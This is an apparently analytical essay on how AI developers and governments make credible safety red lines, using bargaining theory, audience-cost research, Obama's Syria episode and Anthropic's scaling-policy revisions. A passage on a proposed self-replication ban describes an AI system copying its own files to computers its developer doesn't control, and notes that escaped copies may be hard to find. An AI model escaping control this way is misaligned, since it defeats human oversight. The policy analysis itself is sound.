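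Suppose A releases one model half a week early and blames a scheduling problem. Hardly anyone notices. F loses half a week if it lets this pass, but would lose the remaining 5½ by quitting. A then cuts another half week from testing the next model. After eight such slips, A is testing for 6 weeks, and F has never had a good enough reason to quit.

Schelling's remedy is to divide the punishment as well. A donor that threatens to end all aid over a minor misuse of funds is hard to believe, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. A small cut for each misuse is easier to believe, and after a few cuts the recipient knows what to expect. Similarly, F might send the other developers a monthly report on new attacks against AI models, and stop sending it to A for a month each time A releases half a week early. F would lose very little by doing this. It works only if F can detect a release that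 is half a week early, which again depends on what outsiders can see.

### Who can release an AI company

An AI company can use several devices to bind itself to a safety limit. The table orders them roughly by how hard it is for the company to back out of each one.

| Device | Who can release the company | What release takes |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The executive who made it | Another statement |
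| Published safety framework | Senior management, sometimes with the board | A new version |
| Board or trust mandate | Directors or trustees, sometimes shareholders | A vote |
| Contract with an outside auditor | The company and the auditor together | The auditor's consent, or damages |
| Law enforcing the company's own framework | The company for future conduct, but not for past breaches | A new version, with published reasons |
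| Law that sets the limit itself | The legislature | A new law |

A public statement can bind an executive who would lose face by reversing it. But the Future of Life Institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages did not match how the companies did business or the positions they took on legislation. It concluded that a company's stated commitments do not reliably show what it does about safety.

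A safety framework sets out the risks a company tests for, the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, and who makes the decisions. Five of the nine companies in the index had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The seven expert reviewers gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-minus, partly because it names a responsible officer and provides for outside reviews. They also criticised the company for withdrawing an earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

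Another weakness, according to the index, is that the thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards and much is left to the company's judgement. The reviewers also found it hard to see who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives, and Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions. Several frameworks also allow a company to relax its requirements if competitors, who may be parties to the same negotiation, don't apply similar ones.

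The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that wants companies to make unilateral pause commitments. Its reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so they may have missed any numerical thresholds that companies don't publish. An unpublished threshold could still guide a company's own staff, but it can't help convince other negotiators.

There is a reasonable case for qualitative thresholds while the science is young. A number can easily measure the wrong thing, as Pachocki's perplexity limits show, and a company that publishes a bad number may end up optimising for it. A company could partly address this by publishing a number and naming in advance an outsider who can change it, which would move the judgement away from the people who want to release the model.

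A mandate gives the decision to people with different incentives. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A rival that wanted Anthropic released from a red line would have to persuade either the trustees or those shareholders, which is harder than persuading a chief executive but not impossible.

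A contract with an outside auditor binds a developer only if the auditor will refuse to waive it, and an auditor that could lose a client by refusing will be tempted to grant the waiver. The reviewers noted that payments from developers limit the independence of some outside testing, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a footnote on a similar problem, Schelling imagined firms that specialise in holding other people's commitments and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. An auditor with many clients might come close to this, since a waiver for one developer would make the auditor's certificates less valuable to all the others.

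California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow one. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses those thresholds.

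A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so other developers can't waive the penalty as part of a deal, which is an advantage over a private contract. But $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to this penalty. In the formula above, $c$ is small unless there are many violations or the bad publicity does more damage than the fine.

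The cost of release, $r$, may be smaller still. Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A company that expects to break a rule can therefore change it first. This makes the law more effective against a company that breaks its rules by accident or in secret than against one that changes them openly. The law may also encourage companies to set vague thresholds, because violations of these are harder to prove.

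The publication rule does make a red line easier to monitor. If F tells the other five that its framework rules out testing periods under 10 weeks, they and F's staff can watch for changes to that text. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which according to the Future of Life Institute requires independent audits. Audits raise the chance of discovery, $p$, but they don't stop a company from lowering the standard auditors apply. To prevent that, a legislature would have to write the limit into the law.

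### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 people and 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The signatories included former heads of state, Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the call, defines these red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on dangerous AI uses and behaviours. Such prohibitions are rules for everyone to obey, whereas F's red line is a position in a negotiation. Many of the same tests still apply, because governments would have to hold one another to the rules.

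The call did not name a specific prohibition. Its organisers gave examples in a separate Q&A, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance and on self-replicating systems. Some people who favour AI regulation objected that the call therefore amounted to little more than a request for good rules. One critic pointed out that a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of much of the population would fit the definition just as well, though many signatories would presumably oppose it. The critic wanted a red line to mean an identifiable point that triggers drastic action, and argued that AI had already crossed some of the example lines.

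The organisers replied that negotiators should settle the wording. They had not agreed on how to phrase particular lines, and thought that including a specific one could have made the project fail. They also compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, where a safety rule might cap the yearly chance of a catastrophe at, say, 1 in 10,000. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but having one still makes people safer.

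That comparison is sound for a rule that governments have already adopted, since nobody then has to explain why the figure isn't slightly different, but it is less help in getting them to adopt one. The call's demands were too vague for a government to know what to hold out for, and any government could claim to support them. The end-of-2026 deadline was clear and easy to check, but no government had promised to do anything if it was missed.

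In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with representatives from 170 countries. The second will take place in New York in 2027, after the call's deadline. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, told governments they need not wait for all 193 member states to agree on a global structure. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, again called for agreed international red lines in September.

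Two weeks later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* lists 18 other countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The call makes progress by linking a trigger to a consequence, but it doesn't specify the thresholds, and crossing them would lead only to a meeting. Governments could also spend years "exploring" the institution without creating it.

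On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, UN secretary-general António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. That would make late 2027 the earliest target date now on offer for an agreement.

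### A behaviour and a capability level

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* separates limits on how people use AI from limits on how an AI system behaves, regardless of what its user asks for. Its most promising example of a limit on system behaviour is a ban on autonomous self-replication, in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval. Copying is an identifiable event, which makes this ban much easier to apply than one on "power-seeking", since a system that acquires more computing power may be doing what its user wanted.

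Even self-replication has unclear cases, because AI agents routinely start copies of the same model to handle parts of a task. The article fixes one boundary where the behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly not, then narrows the grey area between them through case studies. Starting a copy on the developer's own servers, under its normal controls, might be clearly acceptable, while sending the model's files to a rented computer that the developer doesn't control would clearly not be. Most of the hard cases concern approval, since a company might give its agents blanket permission to improve their own successors.

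The line against self-replication rests on a principle most people would accept, that humans should decide whether an AI system spreads. It is weaker on visibility, because a developer can search its own logs for copying but its rivals can't, and a copy that has escaped may be hard for anyone to find. One of the call's examples would ban systems *capable* of replicating without authorisation, even if they never do it. This wording makes the line depend on ability, which tends to grow gradually from one model to the next, rather than on an event.

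The biggest obstacle is that developers may be unable to comply. The article proposes that they prove before deployment that a system will not cross the line, because punishment afterwards is no use if humans have already lost control. It concedes that for many current language models they probably can't prove this. Taken literally, the rule would therefore keep those models off the market, and a developer that depends on selling them would refuse to sign. Developers could accept a weaker rule that required them to monitor for copying and shut the system down if they found any, but it would do less to prevent the outcome that the article treats as the worst.

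OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a red line at a capability level. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it brings about generational improvements in models in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met its Critical standard.

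Much of this threshold depends on judgement, although it looks more precise than a ban on self-replication. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and people could argue about whether a later step is as large. A company that took five weeks to make such an improvement, instead of four, would still be below the threshold. It could also split one large improvement into two smaller releases and say that neither was a new generation. Confirming a crossing would take several months of rapid progress, and the company would be past the line for all of that time.

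Other developers would find the line hard to monitor, because they can't see how long a rival's research takes. If it became a common standard, it would stop the leading company first while the rest caught up, so the leader might refuse it unless the others accepted limits too. While it remains OpenAI's own policy, OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough to end the halt.

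## What it costs to abandon a red line

A company can always rewrite a red line it controls, so the line is only as strong as the penalty for publicly rewriting it. An *audience cost* is the part of this penalty that comes from people who saw the declaration, such as voters, staff, customers or investors. Most research on audience costs is about national leaders who threaten to use force, because opinion polls can show what voters think of a leader who backs down.

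### Crises that get harder to leave

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Suppose developer F has publicly demanded a 10-week testing period, while A insists on 8. An 8-week standard is worth 4 to F, one for each week above its minimum of 4. If each month of public argument adds 1 to what F would lose by retreating, then after four months F would rather have no standard than back down. A 10-week standard is worth 2 to A, whose limit is 12 weeks. If what A would lose by retreating grows by only 0.25 each month, A can still gain by conceding until the eighth month. A can see that F will soon be unable to retreat, so A has no reason to delay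 conceding.

Both developers in the example know these figures, but the leaders in Fearon's model don't know whether the other side would rather fight than give way. The rising penalty for backing down helps them find out. A leader who is bluffing wants to back down early, while the penalty is small, so one who is still escalating after several months would probably rather fight.

In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength and other factors both sides can observe have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because leaders already considered them when they decided to start it. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals than autocracies, because voters can punish a leader who bluffs.

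According to later research, elites in an autocracy can also punish a leader for backing down, if they have a reason to act together and foreigners can see that they might. In data on military disputes, democracies are no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. An AI developer looks more like an autocracy than a democracy, since its chief executive faces no voters but depends on senior researchers and directors.

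Being able to generate audience costs quickly can also hurt a bargainer. In one later version of Fearon's model, this may happen when the prize is small compared with the cost of fighting, or when the other side already thought the bargainer was likely to stand firm.

### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show resolve. A leader who *ties hands* creates a cost that arises only if the leader later fails to follow through. A leader who *sinks costs* spends something in advance, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens.

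Suppose F would secretly settle for 8 weeks, but getting 10 instead is worth 2 to it. If a convincing signal makes A concede three times out of four, a bluffing F gains 1.5 on average by sending one. Spending less than 1.5 in advance can't show that F is serious, because a bluffer would spend that much too. A serious F therefore has to spend at least 1.5 up front, whether or not A concedes. If F ties its hands instead, it loses nothing when A concedes.

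Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never create a cost and then back down when challenged.

Many real actions both cost money up front and change how well a party would do if talks failed. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing becomes possible in the model. F might similarly build a large testing laboratory. It would not get the money back, but it could run 10-week tests on its own models fairly cheaply if the talks failed, so it would have less to fear from walking out.

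Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone pre-training of its next model is closer to sinking costs. The company can't recover the lost weeks, whatever its rivals do. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, but it creates no penalty for starting again in January.

### Asking the public about an empty threat

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested whether leaders lose public support when they back down from a threat. More than a thousand American adults read about an invented crisis in which one country invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the main difference was the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.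 The penalty was larger the further he escalated before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

The 16 points measure how much better off the president would have been if he had never made the threat. By the time he considers backing down, he has to choose between retreating and fighting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2024) noted that Tomz didn't compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. Trager's two experiments, also on representative samples, measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of the crisis, including war.

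A threat binds the person who made it only if backing down would lose more support than carrying it out. Suppose 50 percent would approve of a president who stayed out, 34 percent of one who backed down and 30 percent of one who went to war. A president who cared only about approval would still back down. F has the same problem if its researchers would be angry about an 8-week standard but angrier if F walked out and left the industry with no standard.

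In an experiment Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published in 2012, participants punished a president less for backing down if they read that new information had prompted the decision. A leader can therefore keep some freedom to retreat, provided the explanation is believable. Schelling had already worried about such excuses, since the other side in a negotiation can supply them.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger asked what exactly people dislike about an empty threat. Some may dislike the inconsistency, while others may think the president shouldn't have threatened war in the first place. Let $S$ be approval of a president who stays out, $E$ approval of one who makes a threat and carries it out, and $B$ approval of one who makes a threat and backs down. The usual audience cost then splits into two parts:

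$$S - B = (S - E) + (E - B).$$

$S - E$ is the penalty for belligerence, and $E - B$ is the penalty for inconsistency. If $S$ is 50, $E$ is 44 and $B$ is 34, inconsistency accounts for 10 of the 16 points between $S$ and $B$. Only those 10 points give the president a reason to carry out the threat, because he already lost the other 6 by making it. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The relative size of the two penalties also depended a lot on who the leader's supporters were.

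A developer's audience is probably divided in the same way. Some researchers may have joined a company because of its safety pledge, while some investors may have disliked the pledge from the start and be glad if the company drops it.

Bearce and Cook (2015) described the results of such experiments as "somewhat mixed" and noted that researchers now apply the idea of audience costs to many subjects besides military crises. The experiments show that people can dislike a broken threat in itself. They are less useful for predicting how much a real leader will lose, because participants read a short story with one clear retreat. Real voters also hear the leader's excuses and the opposition's attacks, and most have their attention on other things.

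### Why leaders avoid tying their own hands

The historical record gives the theory less support. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons in 2011. Leaders think it unwise to make threats that clearly commit them. Voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Voters also care about their country's reputation and honour even when nobody has made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that receive threats don't read democratic politics the way the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard did find that audience costs played a secondary role in a few cases, but in those the public had wanted a tough policy before any threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs.

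Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that if audience costs are large, leaders will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will find few leaders who were punished for backing down. Fearon's own models predict this. But the reply only explains why punishment is rare. If public threats were such a good way to win concessions, leaders should often make very clear ones to commit themselves. Snyder and Borghard found instead that leaders prefer to keep their options open. Kennedy did so in September 1962, when he drew a line over Cuba without saying how he would respond.

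### Obama's red line in Syria

When a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons on 20 August 2012, President Obama said it would be a red line if the United States saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He didn't specify how many weapons would cross the line or what he would do in response.

By June 2013 the Obama administration had concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more support to the rebels. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed 1,429 people, by the American government's estimate. Other estimates were lower, but even those described a large attack.

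Obama prepared air strikes. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama said he would first ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed putting Syria's chemical weapons under international control. On 14 September the American and Russian governments agreed on a plan to remove and destroy them, and the United States never carried out the strikes. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

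Many officials and commentators, including Obama's former defence secretary Leon Panetta, thought Obama had damaged American credibility. Some critics connected the episode with Russia's annexation of Crimea about six months later, arguing that President Putin had learned he could ignore American warnings.

Obama later said he was proud of his decision not to bomb Syria. In his defense, the threat led to the removal of far more of Syria's chemical weapons than a few days of bombing could have destroyed. The political scientist Daryl Press argued in 2005 that governments judge a threat mainly by the power and interests behind it at the time, not by whether the speaker kept earlier promises. Russia also had much stronger interests in Ukraine than the United States did, and it had already gone to war with Georgia in 2008, before Obama drew his red line on Syria.

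Syria's chemical disarmament was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump responded with cruise missiles. Even so, the evidence for Obama's retreat is firmer than the evidence against it, because inspectors could weigh the chemicals removed from Syria, but nobody can observe what Russia would have done in Crimea if the United States had struck Syria.

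The episode fits audience-cost theory poorly in another way. The theory expects voters to hold a leader to a public threat, but polls in early September 2013 found more Americans against air strikes than in favour of them. Obama probably had less to fear at home from retreating than from carrying out his threat, so public opinion made it easier for him to abandon his red line.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

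Anthropic has recently gone through something similar. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

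Anthropic's 2023 policy was fairly specific. The company would test a model each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) increased fourfold, and also every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

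Anthropic loosened several of these terms over the next two years. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of security to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to stop. The company gave a reason each time. It argued, for instance, that the employees who could steal a model were too few to affect the risk much.

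By then Anthropic had also changed its position on rivals. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
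|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use interim measures or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic follows its own plan and treats stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

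Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. It also keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and newly requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. A separate "roadmap" sets safety goals, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

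### Were the reasons new?

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Larger studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

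Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused, the world could end up less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The company therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

If the experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz is a guide, the audience should forgive more of this where the information was really new. The ambiguity of the thresholds seems to have been new. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and its judgements were more subjective than it would like, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The political climate had also changed.

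Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would help by the time it mattered. In 2023 it had also considered dangerous competitors and refused to treat them as an excuse. It could have kept the promise formally by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Abandoning the promise openly at least lets outsiders see what changed.

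The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments, and PC Gamer called the pause commitment the company's "defining safety promise". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

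Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on which promise is in question. It always said it would revise the policy, and it followed the procedure for doing so, obtaining board approval after consulting the trust. But in 2023 it said it expected most updates to be incremental. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the pledge to pause among the elements Anthropic kept in every version up to 2.2. People who chose to work for the company or support it because of that pledge could reasonably have expected more than the publication of a revised policy.

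### What the retreat cost Anthropic

There is no clear public evidence that Anthropic lost customers, staff or funding because of the change. The company doesn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, so a large walkout over the policy would probably have become known. It would be much harder to detect a few researchers leaving quietly or turning down job offers. Anthropic did lose its Pentagon contract by keeping a different red line. That dispute also affected its reputation in 2026, so the effect of withdrawing the pause is harder to isolate.

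The retreat was easy to see because Anthropic published the old and new versions. The company needed no consent from outside its own governing bodies to drop the promise. If the reputational damage was also small, very little bound the company to its promise by 2026.

The promise may still have been useful while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply with the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These are the company's own claims, and nobody knows what the three companies would have done without the policy.

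One case also can't show how much other companies would lose by retreating. Anthropic's customers may care less about a pause than another company's would, or they may have found its reasons persuasive. And the pledge wasn't a demand in a negotiation, so no rival had to decide whether to believe it and concede something, as A must with F's 10 weeks. If Anthropic now says in the private talks on a standards body that it will never accept some term, Google and OpenAI may take that statement less seriously, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

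A company that abandons a red line may also make other companies' commitments less credible. In thezvi's summary of the critics' argument, if Anthropic can't make the commitment, it is hard to see why anyone else should. A developer that promises to pause in 2027 will have to explain why its promise is different. In Fearon's models, by contrast, only the leader who backs down bears the audience cost.

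Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and in November it postponed pre-training. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could have asked whether a threshold required the delay and which safeguards would end it, but now Anthropic can resume whenever it judges that it should.

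## When several parties commit at once

Developer F can win a longer testing period by binding itself, but A can use the same tactic to get a shorter one. Schelling imagined two people bargaining over a sale by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because no message can deter him from signing. Similarly, a company that spends weeks preparing a public position may find that a rival has just announced the opposite one.

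### A good move for each and a bad one for both

Suppose two parties have to divide a pie worth 1. Each can stay flexible or demand everything. With probability $p$, a demand binds the party that made it. Otherwise, that party can still compromise. Two unbound parties split the pie equally. If only one party is bound, it gets the whole pie, and if both are bound, neither gets anything.

If only one party demands everything, it expects $p + (1-p)/2$ and the other expects $(1-p)/2$. If both do, each wins the whole pie with probability $p(1-p)$ and half of it with probability $(1-p)^2$, so each expects

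$$p(1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} = \frac{1-p^2}{2}.$$

The table gives one party's expected share when $p = 0.5$.

| | Other party stays flexible | Other party demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Demand everything | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The two parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by demanding everything, whatever the other does. But if both do, each can expect 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both stayed flexible, because a quarter of the time there is no deal.

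Each party's loss is $p^2/2$, so it depends heavily on how well the commitments bind. Each loses only 0.005 when $p = 0.1$, but 0.405 when $p = 0.9$. If most red lines are as weak as those in Tatur's model, parties can draw many of them without doing much damage.

The game leaves out moderate demands. Two parties that each committed to exactly half would always agree, and neither could take advantage of the other.

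### When commitment is cheap

Moderate commitments are hard to sustain if a party loses anything by making them. Pei (2025) summarises the reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. If two flexible parties would split the gains equally, neither should give anything up to commit to demanding half, since it would do better by staying flexible.

Once both parties realise this, committing to 0.6 is a mistake too. It wins 0.6 from a flexible opponent and nothing from a committed one. A party that instead demanded everything 60 percent of the time and otherwise stayed flexible would average 0.8 against a flexible opponent. Against an opponent committed to 0.7, it would get 0.3 whenever it stayed flexible, for an average of 0.12. The same argument rules out any commitment between half and everything, so the only choices left are demanding everything and staying flexible.

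In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) studied commitments that always bind and reduce the committing party's payoff by a small amount, $c$. In two of the equilibria, one party commits and takes everything. In the only equilibrium that treats the parties alike, both choose at random whether to commit, and deadlock is very likely. With the payoffs used here, each party stays flexible with probability $2c$. If $c$ is 0.2, both commit 36 percent of the time. If $c$ falls to 0.05, both commit 81 percent of the time, and each expects to gain only 0.05 from the negotiation. When $c$ is this small, only the fear that the other party has already committed can deter a party from committing.

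Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that parties in this setting cannot reach efficient compromises, even if they can pay each other. The only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has nearly all the authority.

In their 2008 version, attempts to commit sometimes fail, as in the table. Both parties then try to commit to demanding everything, provided that the attempt itself doesn't reduce their payoffs too much. With $p = 0.5$, a party facing an aggressive opponent gains 0.125 by making its own demand, so at least one party would stay flexible if the attempt reduced its payoff by more than 0.125. The most dangerous device is therefore easy to use and hard to escape. Most public statements by AI companies are easy to make but also easy to escape, which limits the harm.

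The deadlock also depends on how long commitments last. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models commitments that expire at the end of each bargaining round, as when a board gives its delegates new instructions for each meeting. The parties take turns making offers and agree immediately, but the one who makes the first offer does slightly worse. It has no reason to commit, while the other party can commit to the largest share the proposer would give up to avoid waiting for the next round. If a deal in the next round is worth 90 percent of a deal now, committing barely reduces a party's payoff, and the parties can bargain for many rounds, the proposer gets about 47 percent and the other party 53. F's board would therefore risk less by setting a limit for one meeting than by announcing one for the whole year.

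### Not knowing who can retreat

A party may announce a red line before it knows how much a retreat would hurt it. F's managers might find out only afterwards whether their researchers care about the difference between 8 weeks and 10. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models this uncertainty. Both parties announce demands. If the demands clash, each party learns how much backing down would hurt it, but not how much it would hurt the other, and then decides whether to stick to its demand.

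*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies the model so that backing down costs either nothing or more than the total amount being bargained over. Let $q$ be the probability of the high cost. For any $q$ between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the parties deadlock with probability $q^2$. If $q$ is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

The risk is unavoidable when commitments are *less* likely to bind, which may seem odd. To see why, suppose that $q = 0.2$ and both parties are about to ask for half, but one asks for 0.66 instead.

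| Who has a high cost of backing down | Probability | Greedy party's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Only the greedy party | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Only the other party | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0 |

In the top row, both parties back down and split the disputed 0.16 between them. The greedy party's average share is about 0.56, so it does better by asking for more than half. This works because the other party can probably retreat, and would rather do so than risk holding out against someone who can't. An equal split is therefore unstable. If $q$ were higher, both parties would be much more likely to be unable to back down, and a modest demand could be safer. The unavoidable risk of failing to agree may still be small, since it happens only 4 percent of the time in this example.

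Dutta's own model covers cases where, before either side has to decide whether to retreat, both can see who would lose more by doing so. In his example, the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill. It was unclear at first which side the public would support, but Hazare then attracted enormous backing. Rallies, opinion polls and news reports showed everyone that he had more to lose by giving in, and the government eventually backed down.

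Suppose that the costs can take any value and that each party observes them almost exactly. Deadlock then disappears if both parties face the same uncertain cost. When their demands clash, either both hold firm or the party that asked for more gives way, so each wants to ask for less than the other. Deadlock also disappears if the two costs are independent but tend to be high. For any fraction of the pie, the chance that retreating costs less than that fraction must not exceed the fraction itself. For example, there can be at most a 30 percent chance that retreating costs less than 30 percent of the pie.

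A higher demand is dangerous in these cases because it gives the other party less reason to concede, as F's earlier demand for 11½ weeks did. But AI companies may be closer to Crawford's case than to Hazare's. A rival can read opinion polls about AI, but it can't easily find out how many of F's researchers would resign.

### Pretending to be stubborn

Some negotiators won't move even when it's in their interest. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) showed how a small chance of meeting one can delay agreement between two people who are both willing to compromise. Each pretends to be stubborn and waits for the other to give in.

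Suppose F and A each demand 0.6 of the gains from a standard, and each thinks there is a 5 percent chance the other will never accept less. A party gets 0.4 if it gives in and 0.6 if the other does. If each month of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5 percent, a party that waits a month before giving in loses 0.02. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other party has at least about a 10 percent chance of giving in that month. In equilibrium, each therefore gives in at that rate.

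More generally, let $d_F$ and $d_A$ be the two demands and $r_A$ the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to A. The rate at which F gives in is

$$\frac{r_A(1-d_F)}{d_F+d_A-1}.$$

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be truly stubborn. After about 30 months, every party that was only pretending would have given in. Most pairs agree much sooner, after about five months on average. But a pretender still expects no more than the 0.4 it could have had on the first day, because delay cancels out what it might gain by holding out.

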